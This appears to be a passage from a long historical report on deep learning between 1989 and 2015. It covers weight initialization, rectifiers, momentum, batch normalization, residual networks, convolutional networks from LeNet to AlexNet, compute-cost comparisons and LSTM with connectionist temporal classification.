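In 2009, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton showed the method's value for speech recognition. They pre-trained a network with four hidden layers of 2,000 neurons each and reached a 23.0 percent error rate in identifying speech sounds on TIMIT, a standard set of recordings. The best earlier result, 24.4 percent, had required averaging several models. The network had about 13 million weights, roughly 220 times as many as LeCun's digit reader of 1998. A researcher in 1991 could have run the procedure on a small network, but not on one this large.

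Schmidhuber built an earlier form of pre-training in 1991, a stack of recurrent networks that learned without labels. The lowest network learned to predict its next input and passed on only the inputs it failed to predict, so the network above received a much shorter sequence. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), he calls this a first way of overcoming the vanishing gradient. The method worked on sequences with regularities that the lower network could learn. In Hochreiter's comparison, it bridged a delay of 100 steps in a third of the trials.

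By 2015 much simpler changes had replaced this step. Hinton no longer considered it necessary for optimizing a deep network, according to his slides for *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, though it still helped networks perform well on new examples when labels were scarce compared with the number of weights.

### Starting weights, rectifiers and momentum

The simplest was to choose the right size for the random starting weights. Suppose a neuron adds up *n* inputs, each with an average of zero and a variance of 1, after multiplying each by a random weight. The variance of the sum is *n* times the variance of the weights. To keep the signal the same size from layer to layer, the weights need a variance of 1/*n*. The same argument applies to the error signal on its way back, except that it counts a layer's outputs instead of its inputs. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio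 proposed a compromise between the two:

variance of the weights = 2 / (number of inputs + number of outputs)

A common rule until then was to draw the weights evenly from between −1/√*n* and 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the range is −0.1 to 0.1, which gives a variance of 1/300 instead of 1/100. The signal's variance therefore falls to a third in every layer. The signal is 243 times too small after ten layers and about 14 million times too small after thirty. If the layers also have 100 outputs each, Glorot and Bengio's formula widens the range to between −0.173 and 0.173, which is equivalent to multiplying the starting weights by 1.73.

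In the interview on Interconnects, Sutskever said that if the random weights are too small, the signal decays as it moves forward through the network, until the output has no relationship to the input. Gradient descent can only improve a relationship that already exists, so it can't train such a network. He thought researchers had not paid enough attention to the scale of the weights.

Glorot and Bengio tested their rule on tanh networks with five hidden layers. It cut the error rate on artificial images of simple shapes from about 27 percent to about 16 percent. The networks had 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer, which would have been a lot for a 1990s workstation, but the rule adds no arithmetic to training.

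Rectified linear units remove the other part of each factor, the slope. Their slope is exactly 1 for positive sums, so only the weights remain in the product along a path of active neurons. For negative sums the slope is zero, and the path carries no gradient. The AlexNet paper compared rectified and tanh units in a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The network with rectified units reached a training error of 25 percent six times faster. The rectified function also takes less computation than an S-shaped one, since it only checks whether a number is positive.

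Rectified units also need larger starting weights. Rectification sets about half of the outputs to zero, which halves the signal's mean square at each layer, so in 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues doubled the variance of the weights to 2/*n*. Without the factor of 2, the signal's amplitude would be about 33,000 times too small after 30 layers. The group trained a 30-layer rectified network with the new rule, while the same network stalled under Glorot and Bengio's.

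Momentum helps with whatever shrinkage remains. Instead of moving the weights by the latest gradient alone, the procedure keeps a running velocity:

new velocity = μ × old velocity − step size × gradient

The weights then move by the velocity. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the steps grow to 1/(1 − μ) times their normal size, which is 10 times at μ = 0.9 and 1,000 times at μ = 0.999. Gradients that keep changing sign mostly cancel out, so weak but steady gradients have more effect on the weights.

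The 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams already included momentum. In 2013 Sutskever, James Martens, George Dahl and Hinton showed how much training depended on tuning it. They chose the starting weights carefully and gradually raised the momentum coefficient μ, in some runs up to 0.999. On one standard test, which requires a deep network to compress and reproduce drawings of curves, the training error fell from about 0.5 without momentum to below 0.1. That was close to the results of a much more complicated method that also uses the curvature of the error. Computers in the 1990s could already store the one extra number per weight that momentum requires.

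### Batch normalization and bypasses

Good starting weights guarantee a well-scaled signal only at the start, since training soon changes the weights. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization, which corrects the scale throughout training. The network processes examples in batches. For each neuron, batch normalization takes the sum *s* for each example, subtracts the batch average of *s*, and divides by the batch standard deviation, giving values with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Training can then adjust two numbers that set a different scale and average if that works better.

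On ImageNet, a network with batch normalization matched the original version's accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. Researchers still dispute why batch normalization works so well. It adds little arithmetic, and a 1990s machine could have run it on a small network, but the experiment that showed its value needed a large network and over a million photographs.

Highway and residual networks change the factors that backpropagation multiplies together. An ordinary layer replaces its input *x* with a function *F*(*x*), so its factor is the slope of *F*. A residual layer outputs *x* + *F*(*x*), so its factor is 1 plus the slope of *F*. If that slope is 0.05 in each of ten layers, the ordinary product is about one ten-trillionth, while the residual product is 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.6. Highway networks use gates that usually start by letting most of the input pass through unchanged.

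Kaiming He and colleagues compared networks with and without bypasses on ImageNet. Without bypasses, a 34-layer network misclassified 28.5 percent of the photographs and an 18-layer network misclassified 27.9 percent. Adding bypasses cut the 34-layer network's error to 25.0 percent but left the 18-layer network's at 27.9 percent. Without bypasses, the 34-layer network also did worse than the 18-layer one on the training photographs, so memorizing them could not explain its higher error.

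All four networks used batch normalization, so He's group thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to explain the plain network's trouble. Residual connections may have become popular partly because they solve a different problem that remains even when the signal has the right size. A bypass requires one addition per neuron, but it made almost no difference in 18-layer networks, and nobody in the 1990s could have trained the 34-layer version on a million photographs.

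### Ten thousand plain layers

If poor starting weights were the main obstacle, good ones should be enough to train a deep network without rectified units, batch normalization or bypasses. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* by training plain convolutional networks with tanh units, up to 10,000 layers and none of the common training aids. The deepest network correctly classified 99 percent of new handwritten digits and 82 percent of new CIFAR-10 photographs. Networks with 10,000 layers needed about as many passes through the data as those with 1,250.

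Their theory starts from the same product and averages over many possible networks with random weights to calculate how the typical size of the gradient changes from layer to layer. Below a critical weight variance, inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers, and the gradients vanish. Above it, similar inputs drift apart and the gradients explode. At the critical value, the average factor is 1 and a signal can pass through any number of layers. Xiao and colleagues tested this on digit-recognition networks of 10 to 600 layers, and the depth at which training failed closely matched the prediction.

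An average factor of 1 was not enough for the deepest networks. A random matrix that preserves a signal's size on average still stretches it in some directions and shrinks it in others, and thousands of layers compound the differences. An orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects, preserves the size in every direction. In a 4,000-layer network trained to recognize digits, accuracy with ordinary random weights of the right variance was still below 60 percent after about 60 passes through the data. With orthogonal weights of the same variance, it exceeded 60 percent after one pass and reached 95 percent after about seven.

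Convolutional networks needed another fix. Their filters average over neighbouring points, and thousands of layers of averaging blur an image until only its uniform part remains. Very deep networks with orthogonal weights could fit their training images perfectly and still do little better on new images than a network that ignores image layout. Xiao and colleagues solved this by starting each filter with non-zero weights only at its centre.

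Hinton's list of what went wrong in 1986 includes both the starting weights and the non-linearity. Tanh was available in the 1980s and was enough for 10,000 layers, so the non-linearity was probably not an independent obstacle, as long as researchers chose tanh over the logistic sigmoid. Even the mathematics for one version of the orthogonal filters came from a 1994 paper on wavelets, a signal-processing tool.

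The full experiment was still impractical in the 1990s. Each of the 10,000 layers needs about 7 million multiplications per image, because it applies 3-by-3 filters to 128 channels on a 7-by-7 grid. A machine doing 100 million operations a second, a generous assumption for a workstation of the early 1990s, would have taken more than five years to go through 60,000 digits once. A version with ten layers and 16 channels would have taken about an hour, or several days on a machine a hundred times slower.

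### Why the cheap fixes came late

That estimate supports the argument that what was missing was insight. Scaled starting weights, rectified units and momentum add almost no computation to training, and researchers could have tested them on small networks in 1991. Hochreiter's runs took up to a week on Sun workstations, though he shared the machines with more urgent jobs.

Several people also came close to the 2010 rule for starting weights years earlier. Hochreiter knew in 1991 that the product that scales the gradient should be near 1 and that small starting weights made it tiny. Bengio co-wrote both the 1994 analysis and the 2010 rule. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues published *Efficient BackProp*, a training guide that recommended starting weights with a variance of 1/*n* and a suitably scaled tanh. For layers of equal size, that variance is the same as in Glorot and Bengio's 2010 rule.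 Many people still used weights that were too small during the twelve years between the two papers, which seems to reflect a lack of attention more than a lack of computing power.

Before large networks became practical to train, many users had little need for the fixes. With two hidden layers, the old rule for starting weights makes the signal only three times too small, and somewhat longer training makes up for that. This probably explains why users of small networks did not look for a better rule. It explains less about recurrent networks, because Hochreiter and Bengio badly needed a remedy even for tiny ones, and Bengio's group could demonstrate the problem with a single neuron. Better starting weights would have been only a partial remedy, though, because a recurrent network reuses the same weights at every step and reliably storing a bit shrinks the gradient anyway.

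Another reply is that researchers could find the fixes only by running many large experiments. This is convincing for batch normalization and residual connections. Someone who compared 18-layer networks with and without residual connections would have seen no reason to keep them. The argument is weaker for the starting weights, because their formula follows from a few lines of algebra and can be checked on a ten-layer network.

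Computing power also affects how quickly a field can sort good ideas from bad ones. By the late 1990s, the proposed remedies for vanishing gradients included simulated annealing, random guessing of weights, fixed delay lines, curvature-based steps and networks with discrete states. Hochreiter wrote that he lacked the computing time to compare algorithms as extensively as he wanted. The right starting weights look obvious now partly because we know which suggestions worked, but a researcher in 1995 would have had to test many of them.

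An earlier fix might not have achieved much anyway. LeCun's 1998 digit reader, with only a few layers, already classified about 99 percent of handwritten digits correctly. Xiao and colleagues' 10,000-layer network did no better on the same task, and they found that accuracy on new images stopped improving somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers. Greater depth helps on harder tasks with far more examples, which researchers in the 1990s had neither the images nor the computing power to attempt.

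By this report's definitions, the lack of good starting weights was not by itself a binding constraint on the success of 2012. If Hochreiter had published the right formula for them in 1991, researchers would probably have trained ten-layer networks by the mid-1990s and found them little or no better than shallow ones on the data they had. Fast hardware without the later fixes seems to have helped more, at least on digit recognition, since Schmidhuber's group trained deep networks with plain backpropagation on GPUs in 2010.

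## Convolutional networks from 1989 to 2012

Convolutional networks were the main exception to the training failures of the 1990s. Because the core method worked from the start, its history shows fairly clearly what faster chips and more images added.

### Convolution, weight sharing and pooling

In an ordinary layer, every neuron has a separate weight for every pixel. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, and a group of neurons applies the same weights to different patches. The group works like a single filter that slides across the image and detects one feature. Its outputs form a feature map, which records where that feature appears.

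A filter with the weights −1 and 1 can detect an edge in a row of five pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. At each position it subtracts the left pixel from the right one, which gives 0, 0, 1, 0. The 1 marks the edge between dark and light. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs become 0, 0, 0, 1, so the same two weights detect the edge in both places. An ordinary layer would have to learn a separate edge detector for each position, from training examples with edges at every position.

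Pooling then merges neighbouring outputs by taking their average or their maximum. Taking the maximum of each pair gives 0, 1 for both rows, so the next layer receives the same input although the edge has moved. A move to the left would have changed the result, so pooling reduces the effect of small shifts but doesn't always remove it. The exact positions of features often don't matter. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a seven, which has the end of a horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a vertical stroke at the bottom. It is still a seven if these move a little.

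Backpropagation needs only one change: it adds up a shared weight's gradient contributions from all the patches.

One of LeCun's 1989 networks shows how many weights this saves. Its input was a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, and its first layer had four feature maps of 24 by 24 neurons, or 2,304 neurons in all. Each neuron took input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels and added an adjustable constant, called a bias, to its sum.

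| Design of the first layer | Weights per neuron | Separate sets of weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every neuron sees every pixel | 785 | 2,304 | 1,808,640 |
| Small patches, no sharing | 26 | 2,304 | 59,904 |
| Small patches, shared weights | 26 | 4 | 104 |

A network with fewer weights needs fewer training examples. Sharing weights does not reduce the arithmetic, however, because the network still applies the filter at every position. The 104 weights are used in 59,904 connections for each image. Convolution therefore eased the shortage of data much more than the shortage of compute.

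### Zip codes and cheques

In 1988, Denker, Gardner and colleagues at Bell Labs combined a neural network with classical image processing and chose the weights of the first layers by hand (*Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*). A year later, the group used backpropagation to set all the weights. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a network with 9,760 weights on 7,291 digits from American mail. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misread about 5 percent of new digits. Andrej Karpathy retrained this network in 2022 to see what modern techniques would add.

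The network in the table above was its smaller successor. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) cut the weights to 2,578 by removing those that contributed least, and added printed digits to the training set. Training again took three days. The error rate was 3.4 percent on the whole test set and about 4.6 percent on the handwritten digits, where all the errors occurred. About half of the errors came from digits that other software had cut out badly, and another quarter came from wrong labels, so a better network could not have improved the result by much.

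The trained network took little computation to run. An ordinary PC with a signal-processing board and a video camera read 10 to 12 digits a second. Training was slow, which limited the size of network that researchers would consider.

By 1998 the group had LeNet-5, with 60,000 weights, and a set of 60,000 training digits known as MNIST. LeNet-5 misread 0.95 percent of new digits. An ordinary network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons misread 4.5 percent, although it had about 795,000 weights. LeNet-1, a small convolutional network with about 2,600 weights, misread only 1.7 percent. But the best support vector machine misread 0.8 percent, the same as LeNet-5 after training on additional, artificially distorted digits. The support vector machine made no use of the pixel layout that convolution was designed to exploit, and would have done just as well if someone had scrambled the pixels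 of every image in the same way. On digits, at least, a convolutional network was faster and used less memory than the best support vector machine but was hardly more accurate.

LeNet-5 was also part of a cheque reader. Other software located the amount on the cheque and proposed many ways of cutting it into characters. The network scored each piece, and a last step chose the best reading that formed a valid amount. Banks considered a reader worthwhile if it read half of the cheques with less than 1 percent errors and left the rest to people. On 646 printed business cheques, the reader got 82 percent right, misread 1 percent and rejected 17 percent. The previous system got 68 percent right at the same error rate. LeCun's group attributed the gain to a bigger network trained on more data, better use of the rules for writing amounts, and a design that was easier to tune.

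NCR, which makes equipment for banks, had the cheque-reading system running in several American banks from June 1996. That was seven years after the 1989 network, which is not long for an industrial technology. In their 1998 paper, LeCun and colleagues put the volume at millions of cheques a day in one place and millions a month in another, but either figure means the system was in large-scale use.

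LeCun and colleagues wrote that learning had become so useful over the previous decade because of cheap machines with fast arithmetic, large databases and powerful learning methods. People later credited AlexNet's success to almost the same three things. Since the list fits both the success of 1996 and that of 2012, the 16 years between them must be explained by the amounts of compute and data available.

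LeCun's group already believed in 1998, without knowing what would happen in 2012, that compute and data together limited how large a useful network could be. They wrote that in 1989 a network as complex as LeNet-5 would have needed several weeks of training and more data than existed, and "was therefore not even considered". They also trained LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits, and concluded from the results that still more data would help.

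### Graphics cards

Neural networks did badly on larger images when LeCun and others tried them in the 1990s, according to Understanding AI. A comparison of LeNet-5 with AlexNet suggests why. AlexNet needed about 2,000 times as many multiplications per image, had 20 times as many training images, and went through them about 90 times instead of 20, so training it took nearly 190,000 times as much arithmetic. LeNet-5 took two to three days to train on one 200-megahertz processor. AlexNet would have taken more than a thousand years on the same processor, though perfectly efficient software could have cut that to about 40 years.

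Researchers had built special chips for neural networks, some of which could read more than 1,000 characters a second. LeCun and colleagues remarked in 1998 that ordinary computers improved so quickly that such chips soon became obsolete. GPUs avoided obsolescence because video game players kept paying for faster ones.

Neural network researchers began to use GPUs several years before AlexNet. In an essay for the tenth anniversary of his group's DanNet, Schmidhuber (2021) lists the reported speedups over ordinary processors. They were 20 times for ordinary neural networks in 2004, 4 times for shallow convolutional networks in 2006, and 60 times for deep convolutional networks in 2011, the last reported by his own group. Early GPU programmers had to express their calculations as graphics operations. Nvidia's CUDA, announced in late 2006 and in general use from 2007, let them write ordinary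 programs for the chip instead.

Nvidia intended CUDA for scientific work such as weather simulation and oil exploration, but demand was weak. Downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. In 2009, after his group had used CUDA for speech recognition, Hinton told a conference of about a thousand machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia's cards. He then asked Nvidia for a free card, but the company refused.

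Dan Cireşan, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, provided the best early evidence of what graphics cards could do for old methods. In 2010 he used one to train networks without convolution on the MNIST digits. The best had five hidden layers and about 12 million weights, and it misread a record low of 0.35 percent of new digits. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) cut the error to 0.31 percent by averaging seven such networks. They reported that the card was more than 50 times faster than a standard processor, and that training one network took over 10¹⁵ weight updates, at up to 7.5 billion a second. At those rates, one run would take about a day and a half on the card and two and a half months on a 2011 processor. They also estimated that processors in the days of LeNet-5 were at least 20 times slower than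 that, so the same run would have taken more than four years in 1998.

Training methods, as well as speed, changed between 1998 and 2010. Cireşan's group trained its networks on newly distorted versions of the digits in every pass, using a technique from 2003 that imitates the wobble of a human hand. Without the distortions, the big networks would have fitted the training digits too closely. In the group's experiments with smaller networks of 800 hidden neurons, the distortions cut the average error of the individual networks from 1.8 percent to 0.7 percent. The larger network halved that error.

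Distorting the 60,000 digits, which had to be done before every training pass, took 83 seconds on the ordinary processor and 6.5 seconds with the GPU's help. A faster machine could therefore also produce more training data, at least for images that software can distort convincingly. Distortion is less useful for photographs, because stretching a picture of one dog cannot produce a picture of another breed.

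DanNet, from Schmidhuber's group, was a convolutional network that ran on a GPU for speed. In August 2011 it won a traffic sign recognition contest with an error rate of 0.56 percent, against 1.16 percent for the average human participant. The best machine entry from outside the group, by LeCun's team, came third with 1.69 percent. It also used a convolutional network, so convolution alone does not explain DanNet's win. Schmidhuber attributes the win to the fast GPU program. He has an obvious interest in that explanation, but the comparison with LeCun's entry is consistent with it.

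### ImageNet and AlexNet

The contests that DanNet won were fairly specialized. Fei-Fei Li meant ImageNet to cover nearly every kind of object that people encounter. She began with WordNet, a database of 140,000 words, and kept about 22,000 nouns for countable things. For each noun, her team collected candidate pictures with web image search and paid three people to check each picture they kept. A mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea too far.

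ImageNet alone did not bring rapid progress in image recognition. When Li published it in 2009, the conference accepted it only as a poster. She then set up an annual contest on a smaller set with 1,000 categories. Entries using support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, but the second year's results were little better than the first's, and Li began to wonder whether the dataset was too hard for the algorithms.

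AlexNet entered the contest in 2012. A program's answer counted as correct if the right label for a photograph was among its five best guesses. According to Hinton's slides, in a copy hosted by Rutgers University, AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4 percent. The best rival, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.1 percent, and the next teams had 26.9, 27.0 and 29.5 percent. AlexNet's result came from averaging five networks, but a single network, with an error rate of about 18 percent, would still have won easily. Most rival systems passed the images through several stages that experts had designed by hand, and learned from examples only towards the end.

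AlexNet used filters, weight sharing, pooling and backpropagation, all of which were in the networks of 1989, and distorted training images, which were in the 1998 paper. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with five convolutional layers followed by layers in which every neuron was connected to every neuron of the layer before. The newer elements were rectified linear units, dropout, a program that split the network between two GPUs, and a kind of normalization that weakened a neuron's output when other filters responded strongly at the same spot.

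The AlexNet paper reports ablations, experiments that remove or change one component, for some of these choices. The table shows how many percentage points each choice cut from the error rate, first for the network's single best guess and then for its best five.

| Choice | Best guess | Best five |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs, instead of one with half as many filters | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Normalization across filters | 1.4 | 1.2 |
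| Overlapping pooling regions | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Random changes to the colours of training images | over 1 | not given |
| Keeping any one of the middle layers | about 2 | not given |

None of these comes close to the ten-point lead over the University of Tokyo. Normalization and overlapping pooling together account for about 1.5 points, and later networks mostly dropped that form of normalization. But the ablations leave out the refinements that probably mattered most. Krizhevsky and his co-authors reported severe overfitting without dropout, but not how much accuracy they lost by removing it. They also trained on random crops and mirror images of each photograph, and thought they would have had to use a much smaller network without them.

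The rectified units mainly saved time. If their sixfold speed-up in the small-scale test applied to the full network, training with S-shaped units would have taken about a month instead of five or six days. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps but improved results on new images. Schmidhuber argues that both techniques helped but that neither was needed to win contests, as DanNet had won four without them. His point is fair for the contests on traffic signs and cancer cells. By 2012 nobody had shown that it also held for ImageNet, where the network had 60 million weights to fit, although the winner led by ten points and could well have won without either technique.

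### Training times from 1989 to 2012

| | Zip code network, 1989 | LeNet-5, 1998 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9,760 | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Training images | 7,291 | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
| Image size in pixels | 16 × 16 | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224, in colour |
| Hardware | Sun workstation | One 200 MHz processor | Two graphics cards |
| Training time | 3 days | 2 to 3 days | 5 to 6 days |

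The number of weights grew about 6,000-fold in 23 years, while the training time only doubled. Researchers seem to have chosen the largest network they could train in less than a week. Short training times mattered because they had to train many versions to find a good one. LeCun's group arrived at LeNet-5 through a series of experiments with different designs, and had ruled out a network that took several weeks to train. This kind of research is therefore limited by the compute a group can use repeatedly, which is far less than the most powerful machine in the world can provide.

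### AlexNet on a supercomputer of 1997

A rough calculation shows how large the difference was. AlexNet does about 0.7 billion multiplications per image on the forward pass, each with an addition. If the backward pass costs twice as much as the forward pass, which is the usual assumption, one training image takes about 4.3 billion operations. With 1.2 million images and 90 passes, the total is

4.3 × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

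The fastest computer in the world in mid-1997 was ASCI Red, which the American government had installed at Sandia National Laboratories to simulate nuclear weapons. It ran at about 1.07 × 10¹² operations a second on Linpack, the standard speed test for supercomputers. At that speed, the roughly 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations needed to train AlexNet would have taken about 440,000 seconds, or five days. Training AlexNet took about as long on two graphics cards, which ran at about a third of their theoretical speed.

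ASCI Red would have been slower at training AlexNet than at Linpack, which suits such machines well. It had more than 7,000 processors, but AlexNet adjusted its weights after every 128 photographs, so more than 50 processors would have had to share the work on each photograph and exchange results at every layer. Training would have taken 17 days at 30 percent of the Linpack speed and 51 days at 10 percent. Even 10 percent may be too high, since training LeNet-5 used only about 3 percent of a single processor's theoretical speed.

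ASCI Red had enough compute to train AlexNet in 1997, 15 years early, but it cost roughly $50 million, while AlexNet's two graphics cards cost about $1,000. If each machine lasts four years, a single training run costs between $600,000 and $1.7 million on ASCI Red, before electricity and staff, and about $4 on the cards. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because part of ASCI Red's price paid for higher numerical precision and fast links between processors, which AlexNet did not need. Even after a tenfold correction, no university group could have covered the difference in price.

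If finding a good design takes 50 full training runs, the work would take ASCI Red between two and seven years. Two graphics cards would finish it in about nine months, and a few students with two cards each could finish it in a summer. Nobody in 1997 could have justified asking for years of time on a computer built for weapons research to test a method that was no more accurate than a support vector machine at recognizing digits.

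The necessary computing power became affordable about ten years later. Nine of Nvidia's fastest cards of late 2006, at about 600 dollars each, had roughly the same theoretical speed as AlexNet's two, although dividing one network among nine cards would have been difficult. AlexNet's model of card went on sale in November 2010. ImageNet was available by then, so at most about two years of the 23-year lag came after both existed. Greater interest in neural networks could have shortened the lag by some of those two years, and perhaps by a few more if someone had built a cluster of the older cards and a suitable dataset.

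### Images for a run in 1997

If Sandia had given LeCun the machine for free, his training data would still have been 60,000 digits and the roughly 500,000 character images that his group collected for the cheque reader. Cireşan's results on MNIST suggest that a network of AlexNet's size would have read these somewhat better than LeNet-5 did. Banks would have welcomed the improvement, but it would not have changed many minds about neural networks.

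For ordinary photographs, he would have had to create a dataset. Labelling might have been manageable. Li and Deng's estimate of more than 18 years was for all of ImageNet, and the contest's 1.2 million training images are only about a twelfth of it, which would reduce the estimate to about a year and a half. Anyone who could afford ASCI Red could have paid for that labelling. Finding the photographs would have been harder. Li's team used web image search, but in 1997 few people had digital cameras and Google did not exist. Researchers then often used stock photographs sold on CD-ROM, but these numbered in the tens of thousands, so someone would have had to scan or buy the other million.

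Recognizing a thousand kinds of object therefore required both more compute and more data. Researchers with access to ASCI Red but not ImageNet's photographs would have built a better cheque reader, and two years of work on ImageNet without fast chips produced only small gains for support vector machines. Smaller tasks were probably held back mainly by compute. The traffic sign contest used tens of thousands of images in 43 classes, which a determined group could have photographed and labelled in the 1990s. If graphics cards as fast and cheap as those of 2010 had been on sale in 1997, LeCun or Schmidhuber could probably have won similar contests by about 2000 with few new techniques.

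## Long short-term memory from 1997 to speech and translation products

LeCun's 1989 digit reader and AlexNet shared most of their method, but long short-term memory (LSTM) changed more before it succeeded. The version that Google put into phones in 2015 had a gate that the 1997 version lacked, and Google trained it with an objective that dates from 2006. LSTM's 18-year lag is therefore a better test of how much refinements matter.

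### A memory that adds

An LSTM is a recurrent network built around memory cells. Each cell carries a number, its state, from one time step to the next. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, defined the state at step *t* as

s(t) = s(t − 1) + i(t) × g(t)

The candidate *g* is a new value that the cell computes from the current input and the network's previous outputs. The input gate *i* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the candidate enters the state. The cell's output is

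y(t) = o(t) × h(s(t))

where *h* is an S-shaped function that ranges from −1 to 1, and the output gate *o* sets how much of the result the rest of the network receives. Each gate is a sigmoid neuron with its own weights, so the network can learn when to write to a cell and when to read from it. Without an input gate, the same incoming weight would have to let one important input in and keep all later inputs out, and training would push it in both directions.

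Suppose the first of ten inputs matters and the other nine don't. At step 1 the input gate is 0.9 and the candidate is 1, so the state becomes 0.9. For the next nine steps the gate is 0.02 and the candidate alternates between 1 and −1, which leaves the state at 0.92. If the state after step 1 had been 0.1 higher, the state after step 10 would also have been 0.1 higher, because the later steps only add to the state or subtract from it. The gradient is therefore multiplied by 1 at every step and doesn't shrink. In an ordinary recurrent neuron with a factor of 0.5 per step, the difference of 0.1 would shrink to 0.1 × 0.5⁹, or about 0.0002.

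This calculation leaves out the gates' dependence on earlier outputs, which gives the gradient other paths back in time. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber cut those paths. An error could travel back through a cell's state indefinitely, but it stopped once it left the cell and adjusted the incoming weights. They tried the full gradient in a few experiments, found no significant difference, and advised against using it.

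### The tests of 1997

All the experiments in the 1997 paper used artificial data. In the hardest memory test, the network had to recall a symbol from near the start of a sequence after a long run of random distractors. Training took 30,000 sequences with a delay of about 50 steps and 49,000 with a delay of about 1,000, as long as the number of different distractors grew with the delay. With only 50 different distractors at the longest delay, each one appeared about 20 times per sequence, and training took 203,000 sequences.

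Another test required the network to add two marked numbers from a long list, both of which appeared at least 500 steps before it had to give the answer. A network with 93 weights learned this after an average of 853,000 sequences. Training took roughly 5 × 10¹¹ operations. A machine doing 100 million operations a second would finish in about an hour and a half, so computing power was no obstacle to tasks of this size.

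The tests were chosen more carefully than was usual at the time. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had found in *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* that many earlier benchmarks were trivial. They could be solved by setting all the weights at random, over and over, until the network classified every training sequence correctly, and this was faster than using the algorithms the benchmarks were meant to promote. Guessing even beat LSTM on one of the problems from Bengio's 1994 analysis. The new tasks needed too many weights, or too precise ones, for guessing to work.

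Still, the paper gave speech engineers no reason to switch. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber left speech, music and time series prediction to future work. They also listed tasks that the method could not easily learn. One was to tell whether two widely separated bits differ, which is hard because remembering only one bit does not reduce the error, so training has no easier first step. Another was to distinguish a signal 99 steps ago from one 100 steps ago.

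### The forget gate

The experimenters also reset the network's memory after every sequence. Many real signals arrive as a continuous stream, with no marked points at which to reset. Without resets, if a cell adds 0.1 to its state at every step, the state reaches 10 after 100 steps. The slope of the output function there is about 0.0001, compared with 0.5 at zero, so the cell's output barely changes and almost no gradient gets through.

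Hochreiter and Schmidhuber knew about this drift in 1997 and reduced it by starting the input gates nearly closed. A fuller remedy came from Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, who added a third gate, *f*, that multiplies the old state:

s(t) = f(t) × s(t − 1) + i(t) × g(t)

At *f* = 1 the cell keeps all of its previous state, as before, and at *f* = 0 it discards it. Gers and colleagues joined standard test sequences into continuous streams. The original LSTM and the other algorithms they tried all failed on these streams, while LSTM with forget gates solved them easily. In a later re-implementation, cybertronai's *continual-embedded-reber*, the network learns to use the gate to wipe its state at the end of each string.

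The forget gate also brings back a factor that can be smaller than 1. If the gate's starting weights are small, *f* begins near 0.5, and ten steps shrink the gradient to about 0.1 percent of its original size. Adding 1 to the gate's sum raises *f* to 0.73, which leaves about 4 percent after ten steps.

In 2005 Alex Graves and Schmidhuber published two further changes. They computed the full gradient by ordinary backpropagation through time, which treats each time step as a layer. Given the 1997 comparison, this probably improved convenience more than accuracy, since programmers could check the gradient by changing a weight slightly and measuring the effect. They also made the network bidirectional. One LSTM processes the recording forwards, another processes it backwards, and the output layer combines the two, so it can use the sounds before and after a given moment. However, this means a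 live recognizer has to wait for the speaker to finish.

### Learning from transcripts without timings

The transcript of a speech recording doesn't show when each sound begins, but ordinary neural network training needs a correct answer for every time step. Researchers therefore relied on hidden Markov models to align transcripts with recordings. These models treat speech as a chain of hidden states that each produce a short stretch of sound. Some researchers used hybrids, in which a neural network scored the sounds and a hidden Markov model handled their order and timing.

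*Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006) let the network learn directly from the transcript. At every time step, the network gives a probability to each label and to an extra "blank", which means no label. A path chooses one of these for each step. To turn a path into a transcript, the method merges repeated labels and then deletes the blanks, so "a, a, blank, b" becomes "ab". A blank between two identical labels keeps them separate.

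Take a recording of three steps with the transcript "ab" and these outputs:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| blank | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Five paths produce "ab". Multiplying the three probabilities along each path gives 0.108 for "a, a, b", 0.108 for "a, b, b", 0.054 for "a, b, blank", 0.144 for "a, blank, b" and 0.054 for "blank, a, b". These add up to 0.468, the probability of the transcript. Training minimizes its negative logarithm, which is 0.76 here and would be zero if the network gave the correct transcript a probability of 1.

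The gradient moves each output toward the share of the valid paths' total probability that passes through it. Paths with "a" at step 1 account for 0.414 of the 0.468, or 88 percent, but the network gave "a" only 60 percent, so training raises that output. No valid path has "b" at step 1, so training lowers the output for "b" there. The training data doesn't need labels marking when "a" ends and "b" begins.

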